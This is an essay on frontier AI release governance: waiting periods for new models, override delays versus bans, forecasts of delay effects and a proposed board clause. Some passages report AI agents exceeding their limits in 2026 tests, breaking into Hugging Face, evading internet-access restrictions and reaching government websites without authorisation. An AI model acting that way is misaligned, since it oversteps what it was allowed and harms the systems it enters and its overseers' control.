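Release criteria only help if the tests behind them are good, and deadlines can make tests worse. Anthropic's public page of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 account of where the company had fallen short. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out everything a model can do, such as letting it try several times and counting the best attempt. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case.

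The deadline came from the safety policy rather than a launch. Anthropic concluded that testing every three months had pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones, so it doubled the interval. The longer interval may have produced better tests, although the rule looks weaker if judged only by the number of months.

The people who do the testing also matter. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

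### Holding models back by choice

Developers have also stopped work in 2026 when their rules may not have required it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its framework. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

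Eleven days later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which also cited the July incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. One part of the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

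OpenAI stopped again that month. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report, links the second pause to a series of security failures. In one, an agent in a training exercise got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. Late in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

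In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve future ones. The company said that no safety incident had caused the training delay, which had let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It will delay longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

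In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to steer it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but by November it was pausing some of its work. This is fair evidence that a developer can hold back without a rule that forces it to, and it may support the board member who didn't want the company to be bound by one.

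A record of past pauses is weaker evidence about the next decision. The public hears about models a company holds back, but seldom about those it released after an argument. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing failures, when stopping was easier to justify to staff and investors. Several companies were also talking about slowing down at the time, so a rival was less likely to race ahead. A manager facing a failed test in a quieter month, with a competitor's launch a week away, will have fewer reasons to wait.

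Even so, OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises a 30 November essay in which OpenAI proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its own code.

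The essay contains no proposal for who would enforce the limits. In September, OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but by the end of November it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

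## Waiting periods adopted and proposed for new AI models

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were one-off decisions, but the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted on 30 November is a standing rule. It covers every model that advances the frontier of capabilities and applies to research meant to make later models more capable. Others have proposed longer waits, some compulsory. All these waits start when a new model exists, whether or not it has failed a test.

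The waiting periods target recursive self-improvement. AI developers already use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A better model speeds up that work, so the next model arrives sooner. Keeping the newest model out of this loop for a while slows the loop down.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. Its staff can use the model immediately for security work and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Until 15 March, they have to use an older model for research on making the next model more capable.

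Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step. According to a Reuters story in Global News, he said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The exemption for safety work is hard to police. If engineers ask the new model to find mislabelled examples in the training data, the cleaner data could make the next model less likely to pick up bad behaviour, and also better at everything else. Anthropic decides for itself whether this counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives AI coding agents, and reports that one agent twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who could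 in principle check what the new model did during the two weeks.

Tech Trenches raises the same problem about the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. However, Anthropic had already said in a filing on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, that it had put off a training run for more than a month. A false statement in that filing carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

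### Sixty to ninety days by law

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. His other principles for legislation include compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. He also wants the government to be able to block the release or internal use of dangerous models, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

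Amodei prefers a waiting period partly because self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, companies have used AI models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor might do the same. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. A ban on using AI in AI research would forbid even the harmless uses, while a waiting period would eventually allow them all. Somebody would still have to decide which work improves capabilities.

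The 60-day wait caps the speed of the cycle, though a model can still build its successor from day 61. If each model must wait W days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 365/W rounds a year, even if training takes no time. The maximum is six rounds with a 60-day wait, four with 90 days and 26 with 14 days. Probably no company could manage 26 rounds a year now, so the 14-day rule would limit the pace only if training became much faster.

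Amodei gives several reasons for not stopping altogether. He thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and he expects great benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

He also has an argument for adopting a short wait even if other developers don't. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a responsible practice is possible and let competition for staff and customers push others to copy it. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Other developers could easily copy a 14-day wait, but they would need a way to show recruits that they keep to it.

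### Filing a checkpoint with an auditor

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a delay that would leave less to the company. It was posted on a forum under a username on 11 November, before Amodei's essay. Its central rule covers checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing, the developer would have to send an auditor the checkpoint's hash and then wait X days. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact contents, so the auditor can tell whether the company later uses the same version without receiving the model itself.

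A legislative body would set the length of the waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. annawang expects longer waits to become necessary because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss. Some might appear only when many copies work together, when a task takes a long time, or when a model keeps memories between tasks.

Suppose X is 30 days.

| Checkpoint filed | Company can use it from |
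|---|---|
| 1 March | 31 March |
| 8 March | 7 April |
| 15 March | 14 April |

The company can keep training the model during the wait, since training doesn't count as internal use. Once the first wait is over, the company always has a usable checkpoint that is about a month old. annawang considered freezing training too, but decided against it because a freeze would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Their research methods would also keep improving during the freeze, so the next training run would be a bigger jump.

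The rule covers a family of models as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so a company can't avoid waiting by making a series of small improvements. For example, if "substantially" means 10 percent on some agreed scale and a company improves its model by 8 percent at a time, the second version is about 17 percent better than the last model that waited, and the rule covers it. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

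Anthropic's trigger is looser. It depends on whether a model "advances the frontier of capabilities". If the frontier means the best model from any company, a rival's stronger model could exempt Anthropic's next one.

In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a particular incident and not for ordinary research. annawang gives the example of a harmful model already causing damage, whose developer has just trained a corrected version that could counter it. The legislative body would confirm or revoke the auditor's permission within a set number of days. However, an auditor who relies on the company for business may be quick to declare an emergency.

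The three waits restrict different things:

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
| Clock starts | End of training | After development of the model | Filing of the hash |
| Use that has to wait | Research to improve later models | Research to improve later models | Everything except safety testing |
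| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A government agency | A legislative body |

None of the three waiting periods applies to testing, which can also do harm. They would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a security test.

### A wait for every model

These waits differ from an override delay, which would start only when managers proposed to deploy a model that had failed a release criterion. If a developer trains six frontier models a year and managers propose to deploy one that failed, a 14-day wait on every model adds 84 days of waiting a year, while a 14-day override delay adds 14.

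The wait costs more, but the company can't avoid it by interpreting its criteria generously, as it could with an override delay. The company can also plan its tests and staffing around the wait in advance, whereas managers facing an override delay learn late in the process that they may miss a launch.

A wait on every model does not address hot states directly. If managers are under the same pressure after a fixed 14-day wait, they can release the model even if the tests went badly, unless a separate criterion stops them. annawang mentions an alternative, a wait that ends when the developer meets some condition, and the two could be combined. But the developer would then need a rule for what happens when it misses the condition, and would again have to decide who may override that rule.

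A waiting period may also discourage repairs. Suppose tests on day 20 of a 30-day wait reveal a flaw, and the developer trains the model further to remove it. The repaired checkpoint has a new hash, so it must start its own 30-day wait, while the flawed one can be used on day 30. A company in a hurry might then use the flawed version. A shorter wait for small repairs would help, as long as the auditor could check that they were small.

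### How much time the waits buy

Several forecasters have tried to estimate how long such waits would postpone dangerous AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives that group's own projections.

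| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
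| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The superintelligence figures are from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland. The waits buy so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the old model lets a company do research three times as fast as it could without AI, and the new one four times as fast. In a 14-day wait the company gets through 42 days' worth of unaided work instead of 56. Making up the missing 14 at the new speed takes three and a half days. In general, if a is the speed with the old model and b the speed with the new one, a wait of W days costs the company

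W·(1 − a/b)

Over many small improvements, these losses add up to roughly W·ln(S), where W is the length of each wait and S is how many times faster research is at the end than at the start. If S is 10, a 14-day wait loses about 32 days in total and a 60-day wait about 138. The value of 10 is a guess and the formula is good only for short waits, but both results are close to what Gould and Bostock found with the full model. The formula also suggests that the number of models doesn't matter much. If the same progress comes in twice as many steps, there are twice as many waits, but each loses about half as much time.

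According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. They conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. At the ratio of delay to waiting time they found for a 60-day wait, postponing superintelligence by a year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio was lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could achieve a one-year delay if it was willing to.

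The six-week training delay has even less effect because it happens only once and research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

The two sets of results agree well, but both rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland describes the group's figures as medians of wide distributions with high uncertainty. The 60- to 90-day estimates also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If companies could exempt small improvements, the delay would be shorter.

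They also measure only how much later a capability arrives. A test during the wait might find nothing, but it might also expose a dangerous model before it spends a month writing code for its successor, which could be worth much more than a 37-day delay. Lifland would like a longer wait but still sees value in Anthropic's 14 days as practice.

### The case for stopping instead

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates the total delay from a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude, Anthropic's model. He assumes that six more generations will take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. The second assumption is deliberately generous to Anthropic, since research in fact continues. He also says that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

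Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. He particularly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

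Amodei would presumably accept much of this if he shared the premise, since he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. The two sides disagree about how likely disaster is on the present path and how far careful work can reduce the risk. The case for one company stopping alone also depends on whether its example would persuade others to stop.

Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, but he would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing. He doesn't expect anyone to work out within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, even with AI's help. He thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, but America's lead over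 China is much shorter than that. On this view a 60-day wait is far too short to solve the problem, though he still calls it a good first step.

He also thinks that limiting the computing power companies use for AI research would work better than Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would also slow the research that companies do with their older models.

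### Would delays make released models worse?

Another objection is that requiring a delay before public release would make AI less safe. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", builds a model in which any such delay does harm.

Two firms each develop an AI system whose quality q(t) improves with development time t, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. A firm that releases at time t earns

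e^(−rt) · v(q(t)) · s

where v is what customers will pay for that quality, s is the firm's market share and r is the rate at which it discounts later income. Each firm would like to keep improving its system but fears that the other will release first. Both end up releasing at a time t*, when going first becomes as profitable as waiting and going second. In Qi's main example, t* is 0.38, while a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40.

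In this model, the government then requires a firm to announce that its system is finished, freeze it, and wait a time Δ before releasing it. Qi claims that firms will announce exactly Δ earlier and still release at t*. They would freeze a less developed system, and because harm falls as quality rises in the model, the public would get a worse and more dangerous one.

But a firm that announces at time a now earns

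e^(−r(a+Δ)) · v(q(a)) · s = e^(−rΔ) · [e^(−ra) · v(q(a)) · s]

The part in square brackets is what the firm would have earned without the rule by releasing at time a. The delay multiplies it by e^(−rΔ), which is the same for every choice either firm could make, so the rule doesn't change which choice is most profitable. Going first still becomes as profitable as going second at t*, so the firms announce at t* and release at t* + Δ, with the same quality as without the rule.

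The proof in Qi's appendix divides both sides by e^(−rΔ) and correctly shows that the condition for announcing is the same as the condition for releasing without a delay. But the next line has firms announcing at t* − Δ, which doesn't follow. The paper's own assumptions therefore don't support its claim that delays lower quality.

The correction changes the result for Qi's example, in which the delay is half of t*. Welfare here means the value to users minus the harm to society, discounted for time.

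| Case | Quality at release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Delay, according to Qi | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| Delay, with the error corrected | 0.32 | −0.58 |
| Delay, corrected, if testing halves the harm | 0.32 | −0.14 |

In this example, the corrected delay is slightly better than no delay only because releases do more harm than good, and postponing a loss makes it smaller. If the system did more good than harm, the same delay would be slightly worse than none.

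The last row adds something the paper leaves out. In Qi's model, harm depends only on quality, and quality depends only on how long the firm has worked on the system. Testing a frozen system for three months therefore doesn't change how dangerous it is, so the model can't capture the main benefit people expect from a wait. The paper does acknowledge that a delay could be worthwhile if it helped filter out poor systems.

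The payoffs also don't support Qi's claim that, if firms could keep developing during the wait, a delay would improve quality by making them release later. As long as Δ was shorter than t*, a firm that could announce an unfinished system and keep improving it would announce at t* − Δ and release at t*, so the rule would change neither the release date nor the quality. A filing rule based on hashes avoids this problem because each hash matches only one exact version.

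Something like the feared effect could still happen if events fixed the release date. Suppose a foreign rival exempt from the rule will release its system on 1 December, and an American company must release its own by then. With a 60-day wait, the American company must freeze its system on 2 October and lose two months of improvements. The foreign company's advantage comes from its exemption, and Qi's model has no exempt firms.

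After the correction, a minimum quality standard still does better than a delay in the paper's model, because it makes firms keep working until the system is good enough. However, the regulator has to be able to define and measure the right standard, and Qi acknowledges that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice. The model also assumes that better systems are safer, which is reasonable for errors and bad advice. But for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a more capable system may be more dangerous, and two more months of development could increase the danger.

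## Writing an override delay and comparing it with a ban

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set no minimum wait before an override, so a developer that wants one must write its own rule. Suppose a company's new model helps testers break into computer systems more often than a release criterion allows. A rival has just launched a stronger model, and the chief executive wants to release the new one anyway. The clause below would require the company to wait at least 14 days and its board to vote twice.

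### A model clause

1. An override is any decision to release a model that fails a release criterion, or to change a criterion, test or definition so that such a model passes. A model also fails if the head of testing or the outside evaluator says in writing that it does.
2. An executive who wants an override must send the board a written request. It must identify the exact version of the model, the criterion it fails, the planned release and the reason for it. It must also say which test results would make the executive withdraw the request.
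3. If the board votes to consider the request, the company sends it that day to the safety staff and the outside evaluator, and publicly names the criterion at issue. The 14-day wait then starts. Any change that widens the release or weakens a safeguard restarts it.
4. During the wait, the outside evaluator and testers who do not report to the executive repeat the failed test and look for dangers that the earlier tests missed. They report to the board by day 10.
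5. The board votes again between day 14 and day 21. Approval requires a majority of all directors and the consent of a separate body whose members own no shares in the company.
6. If the board has not voted by the end of day 21, the request lapses and the criterion stands.
7. The company may restrict or withdraw a model at any time. During an attack, it may give named defenders up to seven days' access to a waiting model on its own servers, if the outside evaluator agrees in writing. A rival's release is not an emergency.
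8. Within two business days of the second vote, the company publishes the request, the test results and each director's vote, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Every quarter it publishes the number of requests that executives withdrew or that lapsed.
9. Any proposal to shorten the wait, widen the emergency route or delete this clause is itself an override.

If the wait starts on 1 March, the test report is due by 11 March and the board can vote from 15 to 22 March.

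The clause lets testers declare a failure because managers could otherwise decide that the model meets a vague criterion and never request an override. An overly cautious tester could delay a sound release, but only for two or three weeks, since the board and the separate body can still approve it.

Outside evaluators should also be able to dispute exemptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to show developers how to meet the European code and Californian law, gives outside evaluators access to a model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If managers alone decide whether a model qualifies, they can keep the evaluators away from it. METR doesn't claim that its example would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

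The clause could borrow its rules for testing during the wait from the same document, under which evaluators get records of the model's reasoning and versions of the model with few safeguards. A test of the finished product alone may show only that its safeguards stopped that particular tester.

The company has to send the request to the evaluator because outsiders may not find out about it otherwise. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

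Early notice also gives the government time to act. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July. The bill would require licensed private auditors to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict it. If an auditor reached that conclusion on the day it received an override request, the Secretary would know at least eleven days before the release. Without a wait, the model might already be public. Sexton warns that these auditors might approve too much because AI companies would pay them. The same problem arises when a developer picks its own evaluator, so the separate body that votes on overrides should choose the evaluator.

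Public notice tells rivals and attackers that the company has a model with a particular dangerous ability. A company that finds this too risky could instead notify a government agency on day 0 and the public after the vote, but then journalists and customers couldn't object in time.

### Published weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish them, and once other people have copies, the developer can't recall them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Any delay therefore has to come before publication.

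Other developers host the model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that, according to Sexton, effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions.

A host could therefore release a model at once, run the same tests while customers use it, and withdraw it if the results are bad. In an invented example, a mistaken release does $100 million of harm, spread evenly over 100 days if the company hosts the model. Delaying a sound release costs $0.2 million a day. One request in ten is mistaken, and 14 days of testing lead the company to drop 40 percent of the mistaken ones.

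| Average per request | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting 14 days | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Extra harm prevented by testing before release instead of after | $0.6 million | $4 million |

With these figures, the company should wait before it publishes weights, but can release a hosted model and withdraw it if necessary. Withdrawal helps less if the harm comes early. An attacker with two weeks' access can find weaknesses in many computer systems and keep the list after the company withdraws the model. If a mistaken release caused more than $63 million in harm in the first 14 days, it would be better to wait before releasing the hosted model too.

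Withdrawal also requires someone to act. A company with thousands of customers on a new model may be as slow to withdraw it as doorstep buyers are to cancel a roofing contract. The company can reverse the default by granting access that ends on day 21 unless the board votes to continue it. Sexton suggests releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Staged release would also limit the harm during a trial period.

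Publishing the weights of a leading model would give attackers its cyberattack abilities months early, while defenders were still repairing their systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In cyberattack abilities the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer might object that waiting is pointless because somebody else will soon publish a similar model. That objection is stronger if the developer's model only matches weights that people can already download.

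### Three rules compared

A developer can let managers override a criterion freely, make them wait, or forbid overrides. Let p be the share of override requests that are mistaken, L the loss from a mistaken override and G the gain from a sound one. Each day of waiting costs c, the wait lasts D days, and q is the share of mistaken requests that executives withdraw or the board rejects because of the wait. The average value of a request is then

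Free override: (1 − p)·G − p·L

Delay: (1 − p)·(G − c·D) − p·(1 − q)·L

Ban that holds: 0

The delay slightly reduces the value of every sound release and stops some of the mistaken ones. The ban stops both kinds, so it prevents all the harm and gives up all the gains. Under any of the rules, the company can still repair the model until it passes.

The table uses the same invented figures, with a gain of $20 million from a sound override. All values are in millions of dollars.

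| Share of requests that are mistaken | Free override | 14-day delay | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 50% | −40 | −21.4 | 0 |

Free override does best when fewer than about 6.5 percent of requests are mistaken, the ban does best above 22 percent, and the delay does best in between. Nobody has published figures for this share, p, at any AI company, and the people who file the requests will tend to think it is low.

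The result also depends heavily on q, the share of mistaken requests that the delay stops. If 10 percent of requests are mistaken and the wait changes nobody's mind, the delay yields $5.5 million, which is worse than having no rule. The delay has to stop at least a quarter of the mistaken requests to be worth its cost. q could reach the assumed 40 percent if tests exposed half of the mistakes and the board acted on four fifths of those results.

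The wait may also make executives drop good requests, just as a waiting period can keep women who are sure they want an abortion from having one. If executives drop one good request in ten, the value of the delay falls from $9.5 million to $7.9 million, and its advantage over a free override disappears. The quarterly count of withdrawn requests would help outsiders judge q only if they also knew why executives withdrew them.

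L includes harm to people outside the company. Suppose half of all overrides are mistaken, and the company bears only $10 million of the $100 million loss from each mistake. The company then expects to gain $5 million from an override, while everyone together loses $40 million on average. More time to think won't change the decision of managers who count only the company's losses, so the clause also requires the consent of people who own no shares.

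### Whether race pressure fades

The chief executive's alarm about Tuesday's launch might fade before the second vote. If it did, the wait would prevent some mistaken overrides even without any test results. Whether the alarm fades depends partly on how long a rival's lead lasts.

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

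This can be reassuring, because a company that misses one launch may have another chance to lead within weeks. Two weeks also make little difference to a model's relative quality. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about half a point in 14 days. A customer would hardly notice half a point, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, is 158 to 170.

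Anthropic's experience with a much longer wait also suggests that a company can hold a model back and stay competitive. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Yet in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, though without the delay the company might have been well ahead.

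Investors may also be less impatient than managers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

The same seven weeks can also suggest that the pressure will be constant. If the leading model were equally likely to lose its place on any day, a median of seven weeks would mean an average of 71 days. The fading formula then gives only an 18 percent chance that the lead changes within a 14-day wait. Otherwise, the model that alarmed the chief executive is still in front when the board votes again. If the lead does change, the newer and stronger model that takes it may well belong to another rival.

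If race pressure ended as soon as the lead changed, q would therefore be 18 percent. With one request in ten mistaken, the delay would yield $7.3 million, compared with $8 million for a free override.

Seven weeks may also understate how long one rival stays ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, but Epoch AI's count includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 took over from its o1-mini, for example, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also notes that some changes rest on differences within the margin of error, and that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

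A short lead also makes waiting more expensive. A model that would have led for 49 days loses 14 of them to the delay. If the whole $20 million gain came from those 49 days, each day of waiting would cost about $0.41 million instead of $0.2 million, and the delay would yield $6.9 million when one request in ten is mistaken. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since customers don't abandon a model the day a better one appears.

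*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. The alarm over a particular launch may well pass in a few days, but those incentives will still be there on day 14. A company should therefore expect most of the benefit of an override delay to come from the tests and from people outside the race. If it can't pay for two weeks of serious testing, it shouldn't expect much from the delay.

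Competition with China is a weaker reason to skip a 14-day wait than to avoid a wait of several months or many waits in a row. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Two weeks would use up about a fifteenth of the average lead.

### When a ban gives way

A ban yields zero only while it lasts. The board that adopted it can usually repeal it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Let k be the chance that the company repeals the ban when someone wants an override, and suppose that it then decides freely. The average value of a request becomes

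k·[(1 − p)·G − p·L]

If 30 percent of requests are mistaken, a free override loses $16 million on average and the 14-day delay loses $6 million. A ban with a 20 percent chance of repeal loses $3.2 million, so it is still better than the delay. The delay is better if the chance of repeal is above 37 percent.

The comparison changes when the company faces several requests in a row, because a ban it has repealed no longer protects it from later requests. The table assumes a 20 percent chance of repeal at each request and that the company never reinstates the ban.

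| Requests so far | Total loss under the ban | Total loss under the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $17 million | $18 million |
| 4 | $26 million | $24 million |
| 5 | $37 million | $30 million |

The ban does better for the first three requests and worse from the fourth on. If the company expects such a request once in ten years, the ban is the better choice, but if it expects one with every new model, the delay may be better.

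Companies may also be most likely to repeal a ban when their judgment is worst. If 60 percent rather than 30 percent of the requests that lead to a repeal are mistaken, the ban loses $10.4 million on the first request, which is already more than the delay loses.

A board can repeal a delay too, and the company might ignore it. The model clause requires a 14-day wait and a second vote for a repeal. Putting the clause in the framework that California enforces with fines, rather than in a voluntary policy, would make it harder to ignore.

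### Choosing a delay, a ban or both

Supporters of a ban can argue that a delay leads to more override requests. Once a company has a procedure for overriding its criteria, managers may treat a failed test as the start of a negotiation and plan launches around the 14-day delay. When 30 percent of requests are mistaken, each request loses an average of $6 million under the delay, so doubling the number of requests doubles the loss. A ban also spares the safety staff from defending the same criterion every few weeks.

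Supporters of a delay can reply that criteria are sometimes wrong. A test may measure the wrong skill, or a threshold may rest on an old estimate. If the company forbids overrides, managers who are sure a criterion is wrong have a strong motive to quietly reinterpret it, and outsiders then never learn that a model failed. A delay lets those managers override the criterion legitimately and on the record. Outsiders could weigh the two arguments by counting how often evaluators dispute a company's finding that a model passed. If disputes are common under a ban, the ban is probably leading managers to hide overrides.

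When a mistake could kill many people, the size of the possible loss matters more than either argument. Suppose a model might help someone make a biological weapon, so that L is $2 billion instead of $100 million. If only 5 percent of requests are mistaken, a free override loses $81 million on average and the 14-day delay loses $44 million. The ban is better than the delay once more than 1.4 percent of requests are mistaken, and no board could be confident that its error rate was below that.

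For thresholds of this kind, a company can combine the two rules by banning overrides and delaying any repeal of the ban. With a 20 percent chance of repeal, the average loss is $16 million if the repeal takes effect at once and about $9 million if the 14-day clause applies to it.

A 90-day wait would also weaken the motive for repeal. In the example, a sound override loses all its value after 100 days, and the median model loses the lead after about seven weeks. Managers who want to catch up with a particular launch would gain little from a repeal that takes effect three months later. If this cut the chance of repeal to 5 percent, the average loss would fall to about $3 million. However, a company with a badly drawn ban would have to keep it for three months, which may cause large losses if the model would help doctors or people defending computer networks.

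A law could make the ban harder to repeal. Amodei wants the law to block models that pass certain thresholds but lack matching safeguards, and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. thezvi agrees, but worries companies could satisfy legal requirements for risk reports and testing without being much safer.

Governments can also reverse their own decisions. Sexton writes that the order against Fable 5 followed a single report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation, and that the government lifted it without explaining why. Sexton wants a model that fails a compulsory review to stay off the market, but also wants decisions to block or release a model to be reversible where possible and to expire after a set time. A block that expires forces officials to re-examine the evidence. For the most serious thresholds,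 though, the law should keep the model off the market if officials fail to decide by the deadline. Otherwise, they could release it by doing nothing.

The rules have to specify which criteria can never be overridden and which can be overridden after a delay. A ban is probably right for criteria on help with biological weapons and on publishing weights when a mistake could cause great harm. A delay may be enough for a hosted model that the company can withdraw before it does much damage. The board should sort its criteria before any model comes close to failing one, because managers facing a failed test will prefer whichever rule lets them release the model sooner.
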